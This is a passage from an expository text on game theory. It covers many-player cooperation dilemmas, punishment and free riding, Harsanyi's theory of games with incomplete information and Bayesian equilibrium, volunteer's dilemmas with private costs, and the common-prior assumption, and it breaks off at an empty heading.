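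Elections have a similar structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, 25 supporters of a proposal need 13 votes to pass it, so voting is worth the trouble only for someone who expects exactly twelve others to vote. A supporter who knows little about the others' plans may reason that her vote will make no difference if too few or more than enough of them vote. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that the stories of ruined commons in Aristotle and Hume fit such "voting games" better than they fit the prisoner's dilemma. The distinction matters in practice because a group in a voting game may need only a reliable way to agree on who will contribute, while people in a prisoner's dilemma would still want to break the agreement.

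If the pot needs all four gifts, nobody can free ride, and the equilibria are that everyone gives or nobody does. Giving yields 32 if the other three give and 0 otherwise, while keeping guarantees 20. A player should give only if she thinks the chance that *all* the others will give is at least 62.5%. If she treats their choices as independent, she must be about 85% sure of each, or about 95% in a group of ten with the same payoffs. Cooperation can fail even though nobody is tempted to exploit anyone, because a large group is likely to contain at least one person who doubts the others.

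Larger groups can also make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose a defector gets 1 point for every other person who cooperates, while a cooperator gets 2 points for each of them, minus a fixed 10 points. In a group of eight, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though each would get 4 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a group of thirty, if everyone else cooperates, a player gets 48 by cooperating and only 29 by defecting, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium. Schelling therefore described some many-player prisoner's dilemmas as stag hunts with too few people in them.

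The collective-risk dilemma, designed with climate change in mind, adds a chance of disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund, and they see what everyone gave in earlier rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability *p* that they all lose what they have left.

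*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria in terms of the players' total contributions, for any risk short of certainty. If the fund misses the target, anyone who gave something would have done better to give nothing. If it overshoots, someone could have given 2 less and the fund would still have met the target. So in equilibrium either nobody gives or the fund reaches exactly 120. When it reaches 120, a player who gave *x* keeps 40 − *x*, and she would have expected 40(1 − *p*) if she had given nothing. She has no reason to change if *x* is at most 40*p*. Since the average contribution must be 20, the target can be met in equilibrium only if *p* is at least one-half.

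These conditions do not require equal sacrifices. With a 90% risk, four players could give 30 each while the other two give nothing. The four would end with 10 each and the two with 40 each, but a contributor who stopped giving would expect only 4. So the players must agree on how to divide the burden as well as on the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that in the original experiment, only about half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached 120.

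*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* provides experimental evidence that fear of crossing a known danger point makes cooperation almost certain, but that cooperation collapses when people don't know where that point lies. When people know the total needed to avoid the danger, the contribution that completes it prevents the whole loss. If the required total could be anywhere within a wide range, any single contribution has only a small chance of making the difference, so people are again tempted to hold back.

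### Retaliation and its costs

The threat of permanent retaliation can in principle keep a group cooperating, just as it can a pair. In the original four-player game, a free rider gains 12 in the current round and loses 12 in every later one, so the threat works only if the chance of another round is again at least one-half.

But the players cannot aim this punishment at the free rider. Suppose one of the four never gives, whatever the others do. The other three can carry on and get 24 each, or retaliate and get 20, so they would each lose 4 by punishing someone who won't change. Accidental failures also become more likely as the group grows. If each person has a 1% chance of accidentally failing to give in any round, the chance of at least one failure per round is about 4% in a group of four and 63% in a group of a hundred. A rule that ends cooperation after any failure would soon end it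 in the larger group. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* makes the general point that withdrawal protects cooperators from exploitation but deprives them of the benefits of cooperating.

Players can aim fines at one person. In a typical experiment, a player can pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player of her choice. Spending 5 units takes 15 from the lone free rider and cuts his payoff from 44 to 29, which is less than the 32 he would have had by giving. If he responds to the fine by giving from then on, the other three each get 8 more in every later round.

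All three benefit from the fine, but each would like one of the others to pay to impose it. This is the second-order free-rider problem. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that cooperators who leave punishment to others do better than those who punish, so punishment is itself a public good. Fining people who fail to punish raises the same problem again, because somebody has to pay to impose those fines too.

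But the second dilemma can be milder than the first. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) argues that punishment is often in the punisher's own interest when the same people keep meeting. If every act of punishment brings the punisher more in extra cooperation than it costs, she should punish regardless of what the others do. If one act is enough to secure the extra cooperation, the three contributors are in a volunteer's dilemma. With one round left after the fine, punishing costs 5 and brings each of them 8, and the formula gives a 49% chance that nobody punishes. With five rounds left, it brings each of them 40, and the chance falls to about 4%.

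These figures assume that the free rider stops free riding after being fined and does not retaliate. They also assume that more rounds will follow. If players know that a round is the last, a fine cannot change anyone's later conduct, so a selfish player will not pay to impose one. Experimental subjects often punish anyway, which suggests that some of them have motives that the monetary payoffs leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson with showing that, in many settings, a norm can survive even if only some people are willing to enforce it.

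### "What if everyone did that?"

People often object to free riding by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Istrate's agent judged acts the same way in the two-player table. The question is a simple moral test related to Kant's principle that we should act only on maxims we could will as universal laws. In the public goods game, it correctly implies that one should give, because each player gets 32 if all give and 20 if all keep.

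The test is especially useful when each person's effect is too small to notice, because asking about everyone reveals the combined harm. A lakeside resident who tips one can of rubbish into the water may truthfully say that nobody will notice, but if every resident reasons this way, the lake becomes filthy.

The test leaves out how other people will actually behave. When the pot needs all four gifts, the test still requires a player to give, even if she knows the others will not. She then loses 20 units and helps nobody. In Pettit's example, universal disarmament is better than universal armament, but a person who disarms next to an armed neighbour may be subjugated.

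One could instead apply the test to a conditional policy, such as "give if enough others will". Conditional cooperators follow this policy, and it avoids wasted sacrifice. But if everyone in a group follows it, they may all give or all keep, since both patterns are consistent with the policy. They can no longer use the test to choose between the patterns, and they need some reason to expect the better one.

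The test has a different problem in the volunteer's dilemma, where it requires too much. If nobody reports the traffic signal, it stays broken, so under the test every driver should call. With ten drivers, a benefit of 10 each and a cost of 5 for calling, each driver ends up with 5 if everyone calls, and nine of the ten calls are wasted. That is the same expected payoff as in the selfish equilibrium, where nobody calls 46% of the time. Universal calling does guarantee that the signal gets reported, which would matter a great deal if a stranger's life depended on it.

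Schelling gives other cases in which the best number of cooperators is less than everyone. Two cars need only one tow cable between them. In the early 1970s, complications from smallpox vaccination were killing six to eight Americans a year, although the country had had no confirmed case of the disease since 1949. Schelling asks parents to imagine health officials announcing that two-thirds of the population should be vaccinated, and that a child is safer unvaccinated once that many are. Asking "What if nobody were vaccinated?" or "What if everyone were?" would not lead parents to the best outcome, which lies between the two.

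A better version of the test asks which *probability* of acting would be best if everyone adopted it. In the volunteer's dilemma, each person's expected payoff when everyone abstains with probability *q* is

*b*(1 − *q*ⁿ) − *c*(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/(*nb*). In the selfish equilibrium, the right-hand side was *c*/*b*. The extra *n* appears because each person now counts the benefit to all *n* of them. Archetti's model gives the same formula for a group whose members are all genetically identical. (Some economists write a motive of this kind into the payoffs as a "Kantian" preference.) Each of the ten drivers should now call with a probability of about 28%, where the selfish figure was 7%. The chance that nobody calls falls to under 4%, and each driver's expected payoff rises from 5 to about 8.2.

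The ten drivers would do better still if they took turns to report problems. There would always be exactly one call, and each driver would average 9.5. Schelling mentions turn-taking, along with lotteries and compensation, as a way to share the gains when not everyone should cooperate. But all three need organisation, which passing motorists don't have.

Fairness may still be a reason to ask everyone to contribute when fewer would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma calls twenty volunteers for a ten-person job "surplus cooperation", and suggests that fairness might sometimes favour universal cooperation even if the overall outcome is worse. A man who refuses vaccination because his neighbours have accepted it may make the overall outcome no worse, but they can reasonably ask why he should be the one exempted. Choosing who gets vaccinated by lottery would meet their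 objection without vaccinating more people than necessary, provided that those selected could be relied on to accept.

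## Harsanyi's model of players who do not know one another

Suppose the two soldiers at the pass each have a guilt cost of 1.5, so that each wants to stay at his mortar if the other will. Suppose also that each is certain the other is conscientious. Both may still flee. If Soldier 1 thinks that Soldier 2 takes him to be selfish, he expects Soldier 2 to flee, since even a conscientious soldier does worse by staying alone than by fleeing. Soldier 1 then flees too.

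Soldier 1's choice depends on what he believes about Soldier 2's payoffs, what he thinks Soldier 2 believes about Soldier 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi called these first-order expectations, second-order expectations and so on. He thought the infinite regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress. If the expectations are probabilities, each one above the first order is a probability distribution over other people's probability distributions. In a group of ten, each player needs 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

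Von Neumann and Morgenstern had avoided the problem by assuming that everyone is completely informed about the physical characteristics of the situation. Lecture slides from MIT quote them as saying "we cannot avoid the assumption". By the time Harsanyi wrote, Aumann had shown how to define probabilities over probabilities rigorously, but Harsanyi considered the resulting models extremely cumbersome. He looked for a method that did not require writing out the regress.

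### From ignorance to types

Harsanyi assumed that each player is a Bayesian who assigns probabilities to whatever they do not know, then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff.

There are several things a soldier might not know. His comrade's mortar may be broken, which would change the physical outcome of a joint stand. He may have no idea how guilty his comrade would feel about deserting, which affects the comrade's utilities. He may also be unsure whether there is a path down the mountain on his comrade's side, and so what options the comrade has. Harsanyi reduced all of these to ignorance of payoffs:

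1. A payoff is the utility a player gets from a physical outcome. Someone who is unsure of the outcome, or of its utility to the player, is therefore unsure of the payoff.
2. If a soldier may or may not have a path, we can treat the path as always available and give it an extremely low payoff in the cases where it does not exist. He will never take it in those cases, so he behaves exactly like a man without a path.

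Harsanyi's example is an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. We can model this uncertainty in either of two ways. If we describe one of the enemy's strategies as "fire half the guns", the army knows that the enemy can do this but not how much destruction would follow. If we describe it as "fire 200 guns", the army can predict the destruction but does not know whether the enemy can do this.

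Everyone can now use the same formula for a soldier's payoffs, with variables for the facts that only he knows. For instance, both soldiers know that deserting a comrade who stayed is worth 3 − γ, but only the deserter knows his own γ. Facts that nobody knows, such as whether fog will cover a retreat, drop out of the formula because each player averages over them using his own probabilities.

Harsanyi collected each player's private information about payoffs, and whatever others do not know about his beliefs, in a list he called the player's "attribute vector". Each possible list is a type. A type therefore includes a player's information as well as his character, so two equally conscientious soldiers are different types if only one of them has heard that his comrade once deserted.

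### The replacement game

Harsanyi then replaced the original game with one in which chance first draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution, *R*∗, which he called the "basic probability distribution". Everyone knows *R*∗, but each player sees only his own type before choosing. All the players know the rules of the new game, so their information is complete. It is imperfect, because they have not seen all of chance's first move, but game theorists already knew how to analyse games with imperfect information.

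Suppose the soldiers come from regiments that tend to produce similar men, so that their types go together. *R*∗ might then look like this:

| | Soldier 2 conscientious | Soldier 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 conscientious** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Soldier 1 selfish** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A conscientious Soldier 1 can rule out the bottom row, so he puts the chance that his comrade is also conscientious at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. A selfish Soldier 1 puts that chance at 20%. The higher-order expectations follow from the same four numbers. A conscientious Soldier 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that Soldier 2 is 80% sure Soldier 1 is conscientious, and a 20% chance that Soldier 2 is 20% sure of it. We could continue to any level, but we never need to, because a player who knows *R*∗ and his own type has all the information he needs to choose.

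The new game is useful only if it matches the original one. Harsanyi called the two games "Bayes-equivalent" if they meet three conditions:

1. The players have the same strategies and the same possible types in both games.
2. Every combination of strategies and types gives the same payoffs in both.
3. Each type's subjective probabilities in the original game are equal to the conditional probabilities that *R*∗ gives that type in the new one.

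If *t*ᵢ is player *i*'s type, *t*₋ᵢ the types of everyone else, and *R*ᵢ player *i*'s subjective probabilities, the last condition is

*R*ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) = *R*∗(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ).

The table above therefore fits a real pair of soldiers only if a conscientious soldier would be 80% confident that his comrade is conscientious, and a selfish soldier would be 20% confident of this.

Harsanyi postulated that a player will act the same way in two Bayes-equivalent games. His reason was that a Bayesian who is 80% sure of something chooses as he would if he knew it had an objective chance of 80%. The equivalence holds from one player's point of view at a time, since another player may see the situation differently. It also requires a single *R*∗ that fits everyone's beliefs, and for some sets of beliefs no such *R*∗ exists.

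One might object that Harsanyi only moved the problem from what players know about each other to what they know about the model. The MIT slides also quote Aumann's 1987 remark that the model itself must be common knowledge. The traveller in the railway station does not know whether this stranger is honest, and he may not know how common honesty is among strangers either, though *R*∗ seems to require that he does.

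The model can answer this objection in principle because a type includes a player's beliefs. We can add one type of traveller who thinks that most strangers are honest and another who thinks that few are, then add types of stranger who hold different views about travellers. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, credits Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985) and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1993) with later formalizing Harsanyi's argument that the model is general. However, the list of types can become enormous. The worked examples below use simple types and assume that the players know how common each type is.

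### Three versions of the lottery

Harsanyi described three versions of the lottery. He considered them essentially equivalent because the payoffs, the probabilities and the players' information are the same in all three, but each has its own drawback.

In the random-vector model, the soldiers are already at the pass when chance gives each of them a character. Each soldier therefore exists, at least briefly, without knowing what sort of person he is. This matters little if he chooses after finding out. It is a problem if we describe him as settling on a complete plan beforehand, because he could then commit himself before learning his own type.

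In the prior-lottery model, chance selects the people themselves. The army picks two men from a population in which some are conscientious and some are selfish, and each man has known his own character all along. Harsanyi thought this model best represented how such situations really arise, as seen by an outside observer who knows everything the players know in common but none of their private information. But the formal definition of a game requires the list of players to be fixed before any move, including a move by chance, so the prior-lottery model is not strictly a game.

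Selten suggested the posterior-lottery model, in which every type is a separate player. Two soldiers with two types each become four players: a conscientious Soldier 1, a selfish Soldier 1, and the same pair for Soldier 2. All four decide what they would do, then a lottery picks one man for each mortar, and the two who are not picked get nothing. Each man knows his own character from the start, so the model avoids the odd period in which players do not know their own types, but it adds fictitious people. Ten players with five types each would become fifty players, forty of them fictitious. Selten pointed out that his version also has the advantage of working when no single *R*∗ fits everyone's beliefs.

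Sometimes the lottery really takes place, as in Gul's example of two gamblers betting on a die rolled in another room. They can bet on a high number (4 to 6) or a low one (1 to 3). One learns only whether the number is even, and the other learns only whether it is prime. If the die shows 2, the gambler who hears "even" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the number is high, while the one who hears "prime" thinks the chance is one-third. The first gambler can also work out that there is a one-third chance that the second has heard "prime". According to Gul, Harsanyi's achievement was to argue that we can describe every situation of unequal information as if it were such a game after the roll and before the bets.

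*General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) distinguishes "genuine" incomplete information from unequal information about a real chance event, such as a die roll. The mathematics can represent both, but the interpretations differ in important ways. The gamblers have an obvious reason to agree on the probabilities before the roll, because they both know how dice behave. No die roll decided whether the stranger in the railway station would have a conscience, so the traveller and the stranger have no comparable reason to start from the same *R*∗.

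### Bayesian equilibrium

In the replacement game, a strategy is a rule that assigns an act to each of a player's types, such as "stay if conscientious, flee if selfish". A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of these rules, one per player, such that no type of any player expects to gain by acting differently. If *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s rule and *u*ᵢ is his payoff, the condition is

Σ *R*∗(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*) ≥ Σ *R*∗(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*)

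for every player *i*, every type *t*ᵢ and every alternative act *a*. The sums run over all the types the other players might have, and *t* stands for everyone's types together. The left side is what a player of type *t*ᵢ expects if he follows his rule, and the right side is what he expects from doing *a* instead, when everyone else follows theirs.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the replacement game give the Bayesian equilibria of the original, and the other way round. A Nash equilibrium looks at a player's average payoff over all his types, whereas the formula above looks at each type separately. But if one type could gain by acting differently, the player could raise his average by changing his rule for that type alone, so an equilibrium on average must also be an equilibrium for each type.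 (The exception is a type that has no chance of occurring.)

*Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes from Brown University, explains that Bayesian equilibria are Nash equilibria, so Nash's theorem guarantees that a Bayesian equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players, acts and types and players may randomise.

### Soldiers with hidden consciences

Now suppose each soldier is conscientious with probability *p*, independently of the other, and selfish otherwise. Both know *p*. They choose at the same time, with the standard payoffs and a guilt penalty of γ for the conscientious.

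A selfish soldier flees whatever he believes, so we can ask whether there is an equilibrium in which conscientious soldiers stay and selfish ones flee. In such an equilibrium, a conscientious soldier expects his comrade to stay with probability *p*. As when the soldiers knew each other's payoffs, staying is at least as good as fleeing if that probability is 1/γ or more, so the equilibrium exists when *p* ≥ 1/γ. The threshold is now also the smallest share of conscientious people in the population at which they can act on their conscience.

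With a guilt cost of 1.5, at least two-thirds of soldiers must be conscientious for any to stand. If only 60% are, everyone flees, even though in 36% of pairs both men are conscientious and would have preferred to stand together. Someone who saw such a pair run would be wrong to conclude that either man was selfish.

A conscientious soldier's choice depends on the probability that his comrade is conscientious *given that he is conscientious himself*. In the earlier table, only half of all soldiers are conscientious, which would be too few for him to stay if their types were independent. But a conscientious soldier is 80% sure that his comrade is conscientious too, so he can stay. People with a conscience can cooperate even as a minority of the population if they tend to meet one another.

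Everyone fleeing is a second equilibrium at every value of *p*. A conscientious soldier who is sure that his comrade will flee gets 0 by staying and 1 by fleeing, so he flees as well, without guilt. Even if *p* is 1 and both soldiers know it, they may be stuck in this equilibrium.

Universal flight is also the more robust of the two equilibria. The Brown University notes call an equilibrium "ex-post" if nobody would want to have acted differently even after learning everyone's type. Universal flight meets this test because fleeing is a soldier's best reply to a comrade who flees, whether or not either of them is conscientious. The cooperative equilibrium fails it because a conscientious soldier who stays beside a selfish one will wish he had run. Soldiers can therefore settle on universal flight without any idea how common conscience is, but the cooperative equilibrium depends on what they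 believe about it.

A soldier could skip equilibrium reasoning, put a probability on his comrade staying, and act on that. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey rejected game theory's solution concepts from a position of this kind. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. At the pass, that information rules out expecting a selfish soldier to stay. But a conscientious soldier could still reasonably expect a conscientious comrade either to stay or not, because both equilibria are consistent with mutual rationality. To decide which to expect, he needs something else, such as a regimental tradition or an earlier promise.

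The cooperative equilibrium also benefits selfish soldiers more than conscientious ones. With *p* at 0.8 and γ at 1.5, a conscientious soldier expects 1.6 and a selfish one 2.6, compared with 1 each if everyone flees. Conscientious soldiers can also lose by cooperating. If γ is 4, they need only a 25% chance of meeting another conscientious soldier to stay, so there is a cooperative equilibrium when *p* is 0.3. Each of them then expects 0.6, less than the 1 they would get if everybody expected everybody to run. But as long as they expect other conscientious soldiers to stay, they stay too, because they might betray one by fleeing.

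People may also be willing to commit themselves before they learn their own types but not after. When *p* is 0.8 and γ is 1.5, as before, a soldier who does not yet know his type expects 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 2.6, or 1.8, from the cooperative equilibrium. He would gladly sign a binding agreement that both soldiers stay, which is worth 2. A soldier who already knows that he is selfish expects 2.6 without the agreement, so he would rather not sign, unless refusing would reveal that he is selfish.

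Harsanyi argued in Part II that we must interpret Bayesian games as games with "delayed commitment", in which players can bind themselves only after learning their types. He used a bargaining example to show that the usual summary of a game, a table of complete plans and their average payoffs, can therefore mislead. Ethicists, by contrast, often ask what people would agree to before knowing who they will be. Harsanyi did so himself in his work on utilitarianism, which Myerson (2018), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, credits with establishing the theory's modern basis. But even if everyone would have accepted a rule before knowing their own character, some may reject it now that they know.

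Real consciences come in degrees. Suppose each soldier's guilt cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, so that the average is 1.5. Two-thirds of soldiers have a guilt cost above 1 and would stay beside someone they knew would stay. It seems that most of them could cooperate, but the reasoning unravels:

1. Soldiers with a guilt cost below 1 flee whatever they expect, so at most two-thirds stay.
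2. If two-thirds stay, a soldier needs a guilt cost of at least 1.5 to stay, and only half have one.
3. If half stay, he needs a guilt cost of at least 2, and only a third have one.
4. If a third stay, he needs a guilt cost of 3, and practically nobody has one.

In the only equilibrium, everyone flees. The mildly conscientious do not trust the selfish to stay, the moderately conscientious do not trust the mildly conscientious, and so on up the scale. If guilt costs ran from 0 to 5 instead, there would be an equilibrium in which the 72% of soldiers with a guilt cost above about 1.4 stay. The average guilt cost would be only 1 higher, but enough soldiers would be near the top of the scale to stop the distrust from spreading all the way up.

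### Volunteers with private costs

Hidden differences made cooperation harder for the soldiers, but they can make it easier in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *n* drivers pass the broken traffic signal, and each gains 1 if at least one of them reports it. Each driver loses a different amount by stopping to call, depending on how late he is or how much he dislikes making phone calls. He knows his own loss, but the others know only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

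We look for an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule: call if your cost is below some cutoff *c*. Since costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that a given driver's cost is below *c* is *c* itself. A driver with cost *x* gets 1 − *x* by calling. If he drives on, he gets 1 unless none of the others calls, which has probability (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹. He should therefore call if *x* is less than (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹. A driver exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so

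*c* = (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that nobody calls is (1 − *c*)ⁿ, which equals *c*(1 − *c*). The last column of the table gives the earlier result for drivers who all have a known cost of 0.5, the average of the private costs.

| Group size | Chance that a given driver calls (*c*) | Chance that nobody calls, private costs | Chance that nobody calls, known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
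| 5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

As the group grows, each driver is still less likely to call, but the chance that nobody calls now falls. As before, a driver is indifferent when the chance that all the others drive on equals his own cost of calling. With private costs, the indifferent driver in a larger group has a lower cost. In a group of ten his cost is 0.18, so the chance that the other nine all drive on is 18%.

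Private costs also make the people who can help most easily the ones who volunteer. Healy and Pate, in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer’s Dilemma*, describe a puzzle of Diekmann's in which bystanders watch someone drown and only one of them can swim. When the costs differ and everyone knows them, the theory implies that the non-swimmers are expected to attempt the rescue.

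A version with two bystanders shows why. Suppose the rescue is worth 1 to each, and jumping in costs the swimmer 0.1 and the non-swimmer 0.8. The swimmer is willing to randomise only if the non-swimmer stays on the bank 10% of the time, and the non-swimmer only if the swimmer stays there 80% of the time. So the non-swimmer jumps in 90% of the time and the swimmer 20%. This is an absurd prediction and even worse advice. If the costs were private and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the cutoff for two people would be 0.5, so the swimmer would jump in and the non-swimmer would not.

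But the risk of inaction falls as the group grows only for some ranges of costs. If costs run only from 0.4 to 0.6, no driver has a cost near zero, and the chance that nobody calls rises from 25% with two drivers to 38% with ten, approaching 40% in very large groups. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, studied the general case and found that the chance of success may fall as the group grows, but that average welfare always increases, whatever a member's cost.

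We can see why from the cutoff. A driver who does not call expects 1 − *c*, because the cutoff *c* is also the chance that none of the others calls. Larger groups have lower cutoffs, so he expects more. With costs from 0.4 to 0.6, this payoff rises from 0.50 with two drivers to 0.58 with ten because each driver is less likely to bear the cost of a call, even though the signal goes unreported more often. Battaglini and Palfrey found that in very large groups everyone expects as much as the person with the lowest possible cost would.

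These gains go to the people who might act. A drowning stranger cares only about the chance that no bystander jumps in. A larger crowd whose members would find a rescue about equally burdensome may leave the bystanders better off but raise that chance.

Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, introduces hidden differences in another way, by supposing that some people always volunteer because they assume the worst and expect nobody else to act. The others know roughly how common these pessimists are and volunteer less as a result. In Guha's example, a volunteer gives up a tenth of the benefit by acting, and a fifth of people are pessimists. An ordinary member of a group of four then volunteers with probability 37%, instead of 54% in the standard model, and ordinary members of groups of six or more never volunteer. But Guha concludes that someone is certain to act in any group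 of five or more, since a fifth of five is one.

That conclusion depends on every group containing its exact share of pessimists. If each person were independently a pessimist with probability one-fifth, as in Harsanyi's lottery, about a third of groups of five would have none. The ordinary members would then adjust how often they call so that the chance that all the others abstain was still one-tenth. In groups of up to eleven, the pessimists, who always call, would therefore not change the chance that nobody acts, because the ordinary members would call less often by just enough to offset the pessimists' expected calls. In larger groups the ordinary members would never call and so could not reduce their calling any further, and the chance that nobody acts would fall to about 7% with twelve people and 1% with twenty.

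Hidden differences of either kind could help explain why experimenters have generally not found the predicted rise in inaction. But experimenters usually set the same monetary cost for everyone, so any private differences would have to lie in the subjects' feelings, such as the satisfaction of being the one who helped, or in what they expect others to do.

### Randomising without tossing a coin

When everyone has the same known cost of 0.5, each of ten drivers calls with a probability of about 7%. An equilibrium like this is puzzling because it requires each driver to be indifferent between calling and driving on, which leaves him no reason to choose 7% over any other probability. Yet if the drivers chose other probabilities, the equilibrium would no longer hold.

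In 1973 Harsanyi used his model of hidden types to resolve the puzzle. He argued that no two people have exactly the same payoffs and that nobody knows another person's payoffs exactly. We can therefore treat the game as an approximation to one in which everybody's payoffs vary slightly and privately. In that game, almost every player has a definite best act. The others cannot predict it because it depends on small differences they cannot see, so the player appears to them to be randomising.

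The example of the drivers illustrates this when the range of private costs shrinks while the average cost and group size stay fixed at 0.5 and ten.

| Range of private costs | Chance that a given driver calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 17.6% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9.2% | 38% |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 7.6% | 45% |
| Exactly 0.5 for everyone | 7.4% | 46% |

In each of the first three rows, every driver follows a definite rule rather than randomising. As the differences between drivers shrink, their behaviour approaches the equilibrium in which everyone randomises. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, nearly any equilibrium, randomised or not, is the limit of equilibria in which people with slightly different payoffs make definite choices.

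In the randomised version, the one driver who calls and the nine who drive past have identical reasons, and only chance separates them. In Harsanyi's version, the caller found calling slightly easier or minded the broken signal slightly more. The difference may be too small to justify much praise or blame, but each driver can give an honest reason for what he did.

Harsanyi's result leaves open whether people would ever reach such an equilibrium. If the drivers came to expect slightly more calls than the equilibrium predicts, each would have less reason to call, and the number of calls would tend to fall back. Small private differences in guilt explain equally well an equilibrium in which two soldiers, both known to have guilt costs very close to 1.5, each appear to stay with a probability of about two-thirds. But this equilibrium is unstable, because if each expected the other to stay even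 slightly more often, both would stay for certain, and if slightly less often, both would run.

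## Whether players must start from the same beliefs

Every type's beliefs in Harsanyi's lottery follow from one probability distribution, *R*∗, which game theorists call a common prior. People with a common prior can believe different things, but only if their beliefs could all follow from a single distribution. This was true of the earlier example, where similar men tended to serve together, but it is not true of the beliefs below.

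| | Chance that his comrade is conscientious, if he is conscientious himself | Chance that his comrade is conscientious, if he is selfish himself |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1** | 80% | 20% |
| **Soldier 2** | 50% | 50% |

Soldier 1 thinks the army puts similar men together, and Soldier 2 thinks it pairs men at random. Both know the whole table. Let *a* be the prior probability that both men are conscientious, *b* that only Soldier 1 is, *c* that only Soldier 2 is, and *d* that neither is. Soldier 1's beliefs require *a* = 4*b* and *d* = 4*c*. Soldier 2's require *a* = *c* and *b* = *d*. Together these give

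*a* = 4*b* = 4*d* = 16*c* = 16*a*,

so *a* is zero, and so are the other three. But the four probabilities have to add up to 1, so no common prior exists.

The two men would also be willing to bet against each other, because each would expect to profit even though whatever one wins the other loses. Suppose Soldier 2 pays one coin if they turn out to have the same character, and Soldier 1 pays two if they differ. Soldier 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 coins, whatever his own character. Soldier 2 expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 coins.

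### Harsanyi on inconsistent beliefs

Harsanyi called a game "consistent" if some common prior fits everyone's beliefs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he proved that a consistent game has essentially only one such prior. For instance, if both soldiers held Soldier 1's beliefs, the only prior that fits would be the earlier one, which gives *a* and *d* a probability of 0.4 each and *b* and *c* 0.1 each.

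The word "essentially" allows for games that split into separate parts. If conscientious soldiers served only with each other, and selfish soldiers did the same, every soldier would be certain of his comrade's character. His beliefs would be the same whether 10% or 90% of pairs were conscientious, so that share could not be inferred from his beliefs, and he would not need to know it to choose.

Harsanyi argued that we should try to use a consistent model unless we have a special reason not to. He also allowed for "spurious" inconsistencies, which he proposed to remove by adding more information to the players' types. In the soldiers' case, suppose the army is equally likely to pair like with like or to pair opposites, and only Soldier 1 knows which. If it pairs like with like, his beliefs are those in the table. Soldier 2 averages an 80% chance under one policy and a 20% chance under the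 other, so his estimate is 50% whatever his own character. A single prior now produces all four numbers.

But this repair changes the story, because Soldier 2 no longer knows that Soldier 1 expects similar men to serve together. He thinks Soldier 1 is just as likely to expect the opposite.

If we don't want to change the story, we can use Selten's version of the game, in which each type is a separate player. Each of these players needs only his own probabilities, so the definition of Bayesian equilibrium still works if we replace *R*∗(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) with *R*ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ). With a guilt penalty of 1.5, a conscientious soldier will stay only if he is at least two-thirds sure of his comrade. Soldier 2 is not, so he flees, and Soldier 1 foresees this and flees too. With a penalty of 2.5, a 40% chance is enough, and there is an equilibrium in which both stay if they are conscientious. However,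 we no longer have an agreed answer to how often such a pair will hold the pass.

### Building types out of beliefs

Harsanyi started with types and read the players' beliefs about beliefs off them. Mertens and Zamir went the other way in 1985. They started with the endless hierarchy of beliefs and showed how to turn it into types:

1. A soldier's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the basic facts, such as the two men's guilt costs.
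2. His second-order belief is a distribution over combinations of those facts and his comrade's first-order beliefs. It has to cover combinations because he may think, for example, that a conscientious comrade would also be a trusting one.
3. Each further level covers the facts together with the comrade's beliefs at all the levels below.

A soldier's levels of belief must agree where they overlap. If he is 80% sure at the first level that his comrade is conscientious, his second-level belief cannot imply 60%. If everyone's levels agree, and everyone takes for granted that everyone else's do too, a soldier's sequence of beliefs determines a single probability distribution over the facts and his comrade's sequence. We can then define a soldier's type as his sequence of beliefs. Each type determines probabilities for the other player's types, which is what Harsanyi's model needs.

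Describing people by types loses almost no generality, but assuming a common prior is a real restriction. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, points out that the hierarchies of belief players have when they choose already determine whether a common prior exists, even though the common prior is usually described as an assumption about what players believed before they received any information.

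### Why should the starting points agree?

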